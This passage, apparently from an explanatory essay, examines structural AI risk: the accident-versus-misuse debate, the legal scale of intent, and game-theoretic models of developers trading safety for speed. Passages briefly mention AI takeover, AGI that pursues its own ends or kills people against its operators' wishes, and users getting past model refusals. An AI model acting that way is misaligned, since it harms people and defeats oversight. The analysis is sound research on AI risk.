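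Work, however, was describing what the United States might do, not what it had done. In his book *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre found that countries were, with one exception, still keeping people in control of decisions to attack. Many had not decided whether they wanted autonomous weapons and were keeping their options open. Scharre thought it alarmist to say that an arms race had already begun. Countries also have incentives other than competition. Work suggested that authoritarian governments might like such weapons because they would let a few leaders act without relying on many soldiers.

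### When one agent can change the risk

Work said the United States would hold back if its adversaries did. But no country can guarantee that all the others will hold back, and a single reckless one could do great damage. Scharre warned that "it may only take one to start a cascade". The one-agent test can therefore give two answers about the same risk, depending on whether one country becomes more careful, which might change little, or less careful, which might change a great deal.

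The test's answer also depends on how broadly one describes the risk. Uber's engineers could probably have prevented that crash by leaving the emergency braking on, but the pressure on them would have remained and might have led to another dangerous shortcut. A crash investigator and an industry regulator could therefore both apply the test correctly and reach different answers.

One agent's decisions matter most clearly when that agent is a company far ahead of its rivals. A company with a 24-month lead could spend six more months testing a powerful new system and still be 18 months ahead. Because no rival would overtake it during the tests, its decision to run them would largely determine whether a dangerous system hurt people. A company with a lead of only two months would finish the same tests four months behind, and the public might already be using a rival's untested system.

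In his agenda, Dafoe asked whether races are generally more dangerous when the leader is only slightly ahead. He called the idea plausible and important but did not treat it as settled, and pointed to an economic model in which competition is most intense when the racers are far apart. He also asked how well a leader can know its rivals' progress. A company that is two years ahead but believes it is two months ahead may cut testing anyway. The risk would then have little to do with what its competitors were actually doing, and better information might help more than a new rule.

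A single research group can also change the risk for everybody by making safety cheaper. Dafoe distinguished several views of how much it would cost to make advanced AI safe. On the most optimistic view, developers could prevent catastrophe for 1 to 10 percent of the cost of developing the system. The figure is 10 to 100 percent on a middle view and more than 100 percent on the most pessimistic. He expected the governance problem to be much more manageable if safety requires little sacrifice in performance and if small gains in performance bring little reward. A company in a close race might well pay an extra 5 percent for safety, but it is much less likely to pay an extra 80 percent. Technical work of the type Amodei and colleagues proposed could therefore weaken the effect of competition without changing anyone's incentive to win.

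### From incentives to institutions

The fact that one agent can do little gives analysts a reason to turn to incentives only if those incentives are harmful and people can change them. The example of the drug industry suggests that competition does not always reduce safety, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that the effect of competition needs to be established in each setting.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives reasons to expect AI companies' incentives to lead to harm. Companies risk losing customers while they test their systems, and they have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace to their source. Many of those harmed are third parties, such as people depicted in AI-generated intimate images without their consent.

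That is enough to support Zwetsloot and Dafoe's more modest conclusion that analysts should study incentives as well as accidents and misuse. They also claimed that when a situation encourages risky action, getting everyone to change course together is often the most effective policy and sometimes the only effective one. To support "often", they would have needed to compare such policies with technical fixes across many cases, which they did not attempt.

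One of their two recommendations was to bring social scientists and historians into AI policy. People worried about misuse already consulted experts on biotechnology and other fields with dangerous applications, and people worried about accidents consulted machine learning researchers and engineers. Social scientists and historians have long studied how outcomes such as war, segregation and climate change can come about without anyone necessarily wanting them. Both writers were political scientists recommending a larger role for their own field, but they also criticised social scientists outside economics for being slow to pay attention to AI. They added that social scientists would need technical experts to teach them how it works.

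The other recommendation was to create or adapt collective norms and institutions. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can impose the same rules on every company, so that none loses by being careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the biggest obstacle there was usually that regulators lacked resources and competence. Between countries there is no such authority. Governments would have to agree on what the problem is and where to draw the lines, and they would need technical means of monitoring those lines and the political means to punish anyone who crossed them. The essay's examples of success are the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. (The United States withdrew from the missile treaty in 2002.)

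Voluntary promises are easier to obtain, and several leading AI developers have adopted common safety measures this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found only limited evidence on how effective these measures are in the long term.

Dafoe's agenda had described in more detail what an international body might do. The weakest version he considered would only set safety standards, so that everyone knew what counted as compliance. A stronger one would also check whether countries complied and authorise others to impose sanctions on those that did not. A third would have the power to enforce the rules itself, and the strongest would itself develop the most dangerous AI, with a monopoly on the technology. He thought agreement on AI would be harder than in other fields in some respects, partly because compliance is difficult to verify and a country that broke the rules might quickly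 gain an advantage. But he had some hope that new technical methods of verification would make it easier for rivals to trust each other's restraint.

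## Whether accident, misuse and structure can be told apart

Zwetsloot and Dafoe called structure a "perspective", but near the end of their essay they also wrote of "structural risks", as if these were a separate category. Later writers adopted both usages. The choice matters to anyone estimating how much of the danger from AI is structural, or dividing a budget between kinds of risk. A separate argument concerns the word "accident", which some people hear as an excuse.

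### A kind of risk or a way of looking at risk

Sam Clarke, who wrote *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* with Jess Whittlestone, argued that structure is mainly a perspective. The two had been confused about where structural risk ended and other risks began. They defined a structural cause as an incentive that makes even competent, well-meaning people more likely to do something harmful. Both accidents and misuse can have structural causes. Clarke and Whittlestone described the Uber crash as an accident with structural causes. If researchers publish a language model to advance their careers and somebody then uses it to spread lies, that is misuse with structural causes.

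On this reading, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars has ten serious crashes a year. Better software would prevent eight of them, and ending the pressure to launch early would prevent seven. Counted this way, the crashes are 80 percent accidental and 70 percent structural. The total exceeds 100 percent because at least five of the crashes needed both causes, so either remedy would have prevented them. It still makes sense to ask which remedy would do more good, and Clarke recommended asking that instead.

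The post's author leaves some room for a structural category, because some dangers involve neither bad intentions nor incompetence. For example, well-run companies might gradually hand control to AI systems because they cannot otherwise stay competitive. In a footnote, the author accepts calling a risk structural if structural causes are especially important to it, provided people admit that the boundary is vague. In a later comment, the author no longer accepts even that, arguing that things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, often in combination, and that nobody knows what it means for a risk to be "mostly" one of them.

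Others do treat structure as a class. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019) describes systemic risks as those that "do not stem from either accidents or malicious use". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists structural risks beside misuse, misalignment and mistakes. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do virtually all intellectual work at least as well as people.)

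Kyle Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, built the most elaborate scheme of this sort. He calls structural risks "a distinct category" and divides them by whether they start with society or with the technology. A risk starts with society when a company facing close rivals releases a model it has not properly tested, and with the technology when social media algorithms draw people towards more extreme material. Kilian adds feedback loops, in which each side's response makes the other's worse. For example, companies hurry to beat one another, governments invest more in AI for national security, and the investment makes the companies hurry more.

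Kilian admits that deciding what came first is something of a chicken-and-egg problem. He concedes, citing Clarke, that structural risks "can be framed more clearly as a perspective". Elsewhere he cites Clarke's post for the view that most AI risks are inherently structural. Clarke doesn't claim this in the post, and the post's argument against proportions makes a claim about "most" risks hard to state at all.

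Kilian's most practical proposal is an index, similar to the ones that governments and companies use for political risk. It would track how fast AI spreads, how deeply businesses and armed forces build it into their work, whether policy is improving, and how dependent people have become. Analysts would put each measure on a common scale, such as 1 to 10, and calculate a total for a country or the world. Kilian says the index would measure the forces behind risks rather than any particular risk, so someone who thinks of structure as only a perspective could use it just as well.

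Kilian has not tested whether a high total would predict harm. A country whose hospitals quickly adopted a reliable diagnostic tool would score higher on both spread and dependence, yet its patients might be safer.

A strict classification can also hide causes. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) uses a series of yes-or-no questions to sort society-wide harms into six types, with each harm assigned to exactly one. The first question is whether a unified group, such as a company, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If not, the harm is classed as "diffusion of responsibility", as the flash crash of 2010 is. If so, the next questions are about what the creators expected and intended. The type is "willful indifference" if they foresaw the harm and went ahead for profit or influence, without aiming to cause it.

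Critch and Russell's category of wilful indifference improves on a choice between accident and misuse because it covers harm that people foresee and tolerate. But suppose a company releases a product that it knows will hurt many people, because a rival is about to release something similar. The case counts as wilful indifference because one company made the product, and this classification leaves out the rival's role. Critch and Russell say that a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. In this case, theirs might lead a regulator to punish the company and do nothing about the competition.

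One way to avoid this problem is to describe each risk by several features at once. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses seven, including whether anyone intended the harm and whether it follows directly or indirectly. This is clumsier than a list of three types, but it doesn't require deciding whether to classify the Uber crash as an accident.

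### Whether "accident" excuses negligence

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger objected mainly to what the two words imply about blame. X-risk, or existential risk, is the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Krueger argued that "accident" makes such a disaster sound unpredictable and excuses people who should have known better, while "misuse" makes it sound like the work of a villain. He expects companies to release AI negligently and ignore the externalities, as he would with any unregulated technology this consequential. Almost no one wants to destroy the world, he wrote, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

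Krueger also wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He recommended Clarke's post as a primer, although Clarke had argued against claims of exactly this form. The claim avoids this problem if it is restated to say that people's incentives play an important part in most of the ways AI might cause extinction. That is plausible, but Krueger supported it with a general expectation about companies rather than an estimate.

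Several readers said he was wrong about what "accident" implies. John Wentworth associated the word with a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", which he thought was typical of industrial accidents. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Shah thought "structural" sounded like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

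Krueger called this a good point, but replied that talk of accidents still leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful. Shah's worry does have some basis, however. The forum post *What we're missing* defines structural risks as those for which no individual actor or action "can be specifically blamed". On that definition, a company could make a risk structural by making its own part in it hard to trace. According to *No One to Blame* (2026), this can happen with AI when responsibility is diluted across more teams and levels of an organisation, and when people actively shift blame to other companies, to users or to the AI system.

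The industrial examples also show that "accident" and "structure" need not compete. Steven Byrnes mentioned Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979. President Carter's commission had "accident" in its title and assigned plenty of blame. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, examine Three Mile Island, the 737 MAX and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and find common structural mechanisms behind all three. (Since all three are disasters, they can't show how often organisations with the same habits escape one.)

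*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains that safety engineers distinguish an accident, an unwanted outcome, from a hazard, a condition that could lead to one. A rushed launch schedule is a hazard, and the crash that follows is an accident.

Krueger's complaint is fairer when applied to some writing about AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses the Challenger disaster to illustrate accidents that happen despite good intentions, and attributes the explosion to a missing seal. Readers learn nothing from this example about the organisation that launched the shuttle.

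Byrnes and Rob Bensinger had a more practical reason for keeping the word "accident". Byrnes wanted to distinguish an AGI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on from one that kills everyone because they wanted it to. He found that newcomers assume he means the deliberate version even after he has told them many times that he doesn't. Bensinger considered both concepts very natural, even if the terms were imperfect. He thought the trouble with "accident" was that it sounds minor, but he opposed replacing it with "recklessness", as another reader had suggested, because researchers who do not feel reckless would think the warning was about somebody else.

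Krueger answered that "a known side-effect is not an accident" and that "unintentional" would usually be a better word. But he conceded that the distinction between accident and misuse was probably a useful simplification in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which had used it to make the worthwhile point that AI can get out of control without anyone misusing it. He had already added a note to his post saying that his main objection was to treating accident and misuse as the only two options.

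Nobody in the discussion had data on what people infer from the word "accident", and their intuitions conflicted. Olivier Coutu said that road safety experts were abandoning the word because it sounds like a child's excuse for breaking a vase. Byrnes replied that the parents would probably say "you should have been more careful", which accepts that it was an accident but still blames the child. A few months later another forum post, *Proposal*, recommended the term "accident risk" because it might make people stricter. It argued that with heavy machinery, society does not accept good intentions or one expert's brilliant plan as proof of safety.

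### Five ways to ship the same robot

A commenter on Clarke's post suggested borrowing a legal scale that runs from intent through oblique intent, recklessness and negligence to accident. Krueger included a slide on the same subject, adapted from one by Hal Ashton. Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) explains the legal ideas, and the *Model Penal Code*, which many American states have adapted, defines similar ones.

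A person intends a result if they aim at it. Oblique intent covers a side effect that they know is practically certain. In Ashton's example, somebody who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance money does not aim to kill the passengers but knows that they will almost certainly die if it explodes. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligence means failing to notice such a risk when one should have. Any other result is an accident, which nobody could have expected the person to foresee.

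Each row below describes the company whose cleaning robot breaks customers' vases. The breakages are the same in every row, and only what the managers wanted or knew differs.

| What the managers wanted or knew when they shipped the robot | Place on the legal scale | Accident in the 2016 sense? | Accident for Krueger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They also sell vases, and built the robot to break them | Intent | No | No |
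| Tests showed that each robot would break about one vase a month, but they wanted the sales | Oblique intent | Yes | No |
| Tests suggested that one robot in five might break vases, and they did not look further | Recklessness | Yes | No |
| They never tried it near anything fragile, as a careful maker would have | Negligence | Yes | No |
| They tested it thoroughly, but it cannot see a new kind of glass that they had no reason to try | Accident | Yes | Probably |

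The 2016 definition puts four of these five decisions in the accident category, while Krueger would use the word "accident" for the last at most. Incentives probably matter most in the middle three. Managers who knew about the fault could have fixed it, those who suspected it could have investigated, and those who didn't know about it could have run an obvious test. Each of these steps takes time, and a company has more to lose from a delay when a rival is about to launch.

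But the scale measures the managers' state of mind, not its cause. A company without rivals might skip the same test out of laziness and be just as negligent. So even a perfect count of reckless and negligent failures would not show how many of them competition had caused.

The scale is also hard to apply when a company sells many copies of a product. Suppose each robot has a 0.1 percent chance of seriously injuring somebody during its life. If a company sells 5,000, the chance of at least one serious injury is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3 percent, assuming the injuries are independent. That looks like the practical certainty that the *Model Penal Code* requires for acting "knowingly", though no single robot has become more dangerous. Still, it would be odd to call every large manufacturer a deliberate wrongdoer. Car makers know that some people will die in their cars, and few of us call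 that murder. We also want to know whether the benefits justified the risk and whether the company could have reduced it cheaply.

Judging people by what they knew can discourage testing. If the law treats a company that knew of a fault more harshly than one that merely should have known, managers have a reason not to look for faults. Ashton notes that courts sometimes treat wilful blindness as knowledge, which weakens that incentive.

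### Disagreements that change the work

Much of the disagreement over "accident" was about what the word means. Byrnes never denied that negligent developers would deserve blame, and he eventually promised to add a clarification for readers who understood the term as Krueger did. He also agreed that accident and misuse are a poor pair of categories for existential risk from AGI. He gave the example of a war, which he would call neither an accident nor misuse, in which two countries' AI systems each try to win as instructed and wipe out humanity in the crossfire.

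Byrnes and Krueger did disagree about what people should work on. Byrnes wanted researchers to write what he called a manual, a technical plan a team could follow to build AGI without a catastrophe. Krueger considered this incredibly ambitious and thought more people should choose moderate goals. He also thought it would be significantly easier for the world to agree never to build AGI than to agree to wait until it was safe. Byrnes doubted that any delay would last forever, so he thought somebody would eventually need the manual. A young researcher might do better to study training methods if Byrnes is right, or ways for countries to check that their rivals are keeping a promise not to build AGI if Krueger is right. Neither offered evidence on how long a ban could hold.

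Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their designers or users want, can make misuse easier. They argue that neglect of social context has plausibly hidden this further problem for the division of work. A criminal or dictator cannot carry out a long plan with an AI system that pursues its own ends. Training a model to be helpful and honest makes it a better assistant for everyone, including people who want to build a weapon. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, and anyone who can retrain a model can remove them cheaply.

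The trade-off is not inevitable. An AGI that took account of everyone's interests would resist a user who wanted to harm others, and research on making models robust to hostile inputs may reduce misuse without making them more obedient. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion necessarily speculative. They cite two earlier studies in which people planning a biological attack did not do significantly better with a language model than with the internet alone, but they also cite company reports from 2025 that suggest newer models help more.

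Their explanation for why researchers overlooked the problem is less convincing. They themselves report that the developers of constitutional AI, a method in which one AI system supplies feedback for training another, acknowledged in 2022 that the method would make harmful systems easier to train. So at least some people working on alignment had noticed the problem.

If the argument is right, more government funding for alignment research might lower the risk of an AI takeover while raising the risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that weakening competitive races, for example by stopping or slowing especially dangerous kinds of AI development, may reduce both risks. They suggest that outside risk assessments before release and clearer liability for harm may also lower one risk without raising the other. They are less sure about publishing a powerful model's weights, which lets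 independent safety researchers study the model and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, but also makes the model available to people who want to misuse it.

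## Mathematical models of developers who compete on speed and safety

Zwetsloot and Dafoe relied on examples to argue that competition makes developers less careful. Other researchers have tried to derive that conclusion from explicit assumptions about what developers want and can do. If a derivation is valid, anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which assumption is wrong. But no derivation can measure how much competition affects a real company, and small changes to the assumptions sometimes reverse the result.

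### A race between two teams

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which is almost three years older than *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* (its skill and resources) and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level.

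A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's safe win. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of its closest rival by Δ, the leader's level of safety can be derived in a few steps.

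1. The leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the rival has to make up the difference in capability, so it must set its own safety slightly below *s* − Δ.
2. If the rival does this, it wins and can expect a payoff of about *s* − Δ.
3. If it stays behind, the leader wins and the rival can expect (1 − *e*)*s*.
4. The rival therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.
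5. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula with a shorter explanation. If Δ = 0.3 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. If Δ stays the same and *e* = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the risk is 40 percent. The teams' skills and technology are the same in both cases, and only how much they mind losing changes.

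Applying the one-agent test to the model also shows that one team's restraint can greatly reduce the risk. Suppose there are only two teams, *e* = 1, and the leader insists on complete safety. The rival then wins with a safety level just under 0.7, since it needs to be only slightly faster than the leader. The risk falls from 70 percent to about 30 percent, even though the careful team has lost. The leader won't choose complete safety, however, because a rival's safe win is worth nothing to a team with *e* = 1.

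### Rivals, information and shared profits

The gap between the top two teams depends partly on luck, so Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. A high *µ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. With *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 and everyone's capabilities public, their formula gives an average risk of about 42 percent for two teams and 67 percent for five. The risk is higher with five teams because the second-best team is usually closer behind the best.

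Information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams and the same values of *µ* and *e*, the risk is 42 percent when all capabilities are public, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and zero when no team knows even its own. A team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut its precautions, while a team that knows nothing has to choose a level of safety that makes sense on average. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust one another and reach agreements.

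A race can be more dangerous when one side is slightly behind than when the two are level. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe modelled states that decide whether to use a new technology before learning how to make it safe. When the states are highly hostile and one is fairly close behind the other, the one behind is willing to sacrifice safety for a chance at an advantage. If it then catches up, the shared risk falls. This result partly answers Dafoe's 2018 question about close races.

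In principle, enmity is easier to change than the gap between teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to the Armstrong model, in which every company promises to give away a share of any enormous profits it makes from AI. Winning is then worth less compared with losing, so the companies race as if they had less enmity. If they pledge half the profits and value a donated dollar at 60 percent of a dollar they keep, the effective value of *e* falls from 1 to 0.625. With Δ = 0.3, this reduces the risk from 70 to 52 percent.

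Bova and colleagues found that companies gain most from joining such a pledge when the competition is most dangerous. They suggest that it should take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no company gives up an advantage alone. But the companies also have to believe that the winner will pay, and a company with transformative AI might be able to disrupt any legal case against it.

### Two ways to make AI safer

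Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. Technical research might make this reduction smaller. Their paper has no separate symbol for the size of the reduction, but one can be added using the same steps. If each unit of safety reduces speed by *k* units, a team's score is *c* − *ks*. The rival must then cut its safety by Δ/*k* to overtake the leader, and the leader's safety becomes Δ/(*ke*) or 1, whichever is smaller.

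With Δ = 0.3 and *e* = 1, halving *k* from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.3 to 0.6 and cuts the risk from 70 to 40 percent. Halving enmity had the same effect. If *k* falls to 0.3, the leader can be completely safe and still win. Someone who sees AI safety as a technical problem and someone who sees it as an incentive problem could therefore recommend different remedies for the same race and both be right.

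Mathematically, the extension only changes the scale, because halving *k* is the same as doubling every team's capability, which doubles *µ*. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little to change how much capability matters, because the technology largely determines it. Their best suggestion was to steer research toward approaches where taking risks adds little speed.

Some safety research might make carelessness less dangerous rather than make precautions less burdensome, and the same model then gives a more discouraging result. Suppose, in another extension of the model, that a breakthrough halves the probability of disaster at every level of precaution. With Δ = 0.3 and *e* = 0.5, the risk was 40 percent, so it would fall to 20 percent if nobody changed their behaviour. But cutting corners is now half as dangerous, and the winner is more likely to avoid a disaster and keep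 the prize. The rival becomes willing to abandon all its precautions, and the leader has to lower its own *s* from 0.6 to 0.3 to stay ahead. The risk therefore falls only to 35 percent.

### When a safety gain turns into extra speed

Risk compensation means taking more risk because something has become safer. In *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell reviews some of the evidence. A 1975 study by Sam Peltzman found that American drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, and the evidence for a large effect is especially strong in NASCAR racing. Many other studies have found little or no compensation. Trammell still thinks the effect is real, since people would obviously drive more carefully if their steering wheels had metal spikes pointing at their chests.

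Risk compensation can occur without a rival. In one of Trammell's examples, a single AI company chooses how capable a system to release. If the system has capability *C* and others have already done an amount *S* of safety work, the system avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − *C*²/*S*. The company gets a benefit of *C* if catastrophe is avoided, so it does best by choosing *C* = √(*S*/3). Quadrupling the safety work from *S* = 3 to *S* = 12 therefore raises the capability of the released system from 1 to 2 and leaves the probability of avoiding catastrophe at two thirds.

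If the company could not build a system with a capability above 1, the extra safety work would raise the probability of survival to about 92 percent. Trammell uses aircraft to illustrate the difference. Early improvements in safety probably led to more crashes, because nobody would have flown regularly in something as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first prototypes. Once people were flying widely, further improvements made each flight much safer, since airlines had little to gain by flying more recklessly.

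Competition strengthens the temptation to trade safety for performance. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe developed a model of what they call the safety-performance tradeoff, and the research group Modeling Cooperation turned it into an interactive web app in 2022. In the model, a company can choose a more powerful but riskier system, and the extra performance helps it beat its rivals if no disaster happens. A safety breakthrough makes a system with any given level of performance safer, but it also makes riskier systems more attractive. In some cases, the companies increase performance so much that the breakthrough does not change the overall risk.

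This happens when companies are holding back for the sake of safety and could still gain a lot from better performance. It doesn't happen when they are already at the performance boundary, the point beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. There they have nothing to spend the extra safety on, so the risk falls. Small breakthroughs may therefore do nothing until safety becomes cheap enough for companies to reach the boundary, after which further progress helps. Safety research may do the most good when companies care least about safety, because reckless companies are the ones most likely to be at the boundary already. (If the same research also makes more powerful systems possible, some risk compensation returns.)

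A breakthrough can even increase total risk in this model, but only if it works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers these assumptions quite restrictive and the result "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Trammell also expects only partial compensation in most cases, partly because companies take time to respond.

How well these models describe AI companies depends on how much the companies restrain themselves. One reader of Trammell's post doubted that they were doing so meaningfully and thought they might never. If they don't, safety work is simply good. Trammell agreed that companies showed little restraint in 2024, but thought there was a good chance this would change as AI became more dangerous. He advises safety researchers, other things being equal, to concentrate on the safety of systems that companies would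 release anyway. A method that mainly helps with systems too dangerous to release is more likely to bring their release forward.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a "safety tax" to represent how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. The tax can be zero or even negative, removing the tradeoff between safety and performance, if only safe systems sell well, as may be true of self-driving cars. In the model, when the competitors are identical, cheaper computing power makes AI safer if the tax is low and more dangerous if it is high. A large enough subsidy to one company always makes a safe outcome very likely, because its rivals can no longer compete, which leaves it free to be careful. A small subsidy can make AI less safe by making the competitors more evenly matched.

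### Whether fear of disaster can stop a race

In the Armstrong model, each team chooses its safety level once, but real companies can slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change their speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than capability advances at full speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

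Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, but both earn more if they advance together. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 4 percent a year if they raced, and safety research advances half as fast as racing firms do. If the firms kept pace with safety research, their profits would grow by 2 percent a year. If they start with equal capability, exactly matched to safety, both would prefer pacing to racing only if racing brought an effective risk of disaster of more than 2 percent a year.

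Even then, each firm might race because it expected the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that, of racing and pacing, only racing is stable when the risk is low, only pacing is stable when the risk is high, and both are stable in between. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. But when the danger grows in proportion to capability's lead over safety, racing can remain stable even if safety research advances almost at full speed.

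They also find that hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival notices. Firms in this newer model can respond to what they see, so visible progress discourages cheating, since a firm that speeds up may provoke its rival into doing the same. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, which seems to contradict this finding, comes from a model in which rivals make no later move. In that model, learning that a rival is close only gives a team a reason to cut corners.

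*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion about fear, arguing that the possible catastrophe has no influence on whether players wait or deploy, however large it is. In its model, a catastrophe hurts the winner and the loser equally, so it cancels out when players compare waiting with deploying. It does not cancel out in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a leading firm that pauses reduces the danger while safety research catches up. So whether fear makes companies careful depends partly on whether one company's delay makes disaster less likely or lets a rival cause it.

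How bad a disaster would be compared with losing also matters. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider two states that can either pause the development of superintelligence or race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, losing could be as bad as a disaster, but a disaster could not be worse than the worst kind of loss. Roussel and colleagues drop that limit. If the states consider a catastrophe bad enough, each is better off pausing whatever the other does. If they fear it less, each may want to pause only if the other does, so they need to trust each other. When they are almost level and fear losing more than catastrophe, both race. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause is currently limited but growing as more people take the danger seriously.

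In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that once the market exceeds a critical size, companies keep racing towards something that none of them expects to benefit from. Dividing the same total resources among more companies also leads them to spend more on speed and less on safety.

All these models assume that players weigh the risks correctly, or at least consistently, but people may not. In the laboratory race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players showed no clear response to the level of risk.

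### A race in months and percentages

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tried to quantify these pressures in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The analysis covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each decide how much of their computing power to use to make their models more capable. They devote 5 percent to safety research and use the rest to serve customers.

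Knowledge about safety accumulates over time, so a slower company is better prepared when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months at each level with a dangerous system in use. A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys the prize for all of them. If there is no catastrophe, a company that arrives a year before a rival is 2.5 times as likely as that rival to win the prize.

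In Gan's main scenario, three racing companies spend 50 percent of their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A common rule that gives all three the same research share, chosen to maximise their combined payoff, extends the time to 69 months and lowers the probability to 5.8 percent. This rule drastically cuts capability research, to 0.06 percent of computing power. If a rule could delay the finish by no more than 12 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 47 percent.

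The reason for the difference is how much a month of delay has to reduce the danger before a company will accept it. Gan's formula for that reduction is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*. Here *N* is the number of companies and *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future rewards. The symbol *κ* stands for how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* for the prize's share of the industry's final value. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 percent, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the required reduction is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. (These percentages refer to cumulative hazard, which is roughly the monthly risks added together.)

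Under the common rule, the required reduction is only 0.25 percent. The companies all arrive together, so the prize gives none of them a reason to hurry. The rule also covers the whole danger, whereas a company that decides alone counts only the third of its added danger that falls on itself, which is why the formula multiplies *r* by 3. The other two-thirds is an externality, like the delivery company's crashes.

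More safety research helps the racing companies, but much less than the common rule does.

| Computing power each company spends on safety | Share it spends on capability when racing | Risk of catastrophe when racing | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

As safety spending rises, the companies also spend more on capability, which is risk compensation again. Gan therefore expects the race to continue under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers safety audits but not speed. The model probably exaggerates this response because it leaves out the revenue that real companies need from serving customers. With 25 percent of their spending on safety, the modeled companies put the rest into capability research and stop serving customers.

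Gan also calculates what happens if one company slows down alone. If it adopts the common rule's research share, its rivals slow from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is about a quarter of the reduction when the rule binds everyone. By the one-agent test, most of the danger in this scenario is structural, but a single company can still make a considerable difference.

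The share of the risk that comes from the contest for the prize depends on the order in which Gan removes the two causes. If he removes the contest first, that closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If he first makes each company count all the danger it adds, removing the contest closes only the last 39 percent. The same problem arises in dividing responsibility between the causes of the self-driving car crashes that happened for two reasons at once.

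Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also tries a 25 percent risk at full speed. Racing then has a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 3.8 percent under the common rule. The contest accounts for 44 percent of the gap, averaged over the two orders, instead of 65 percent.

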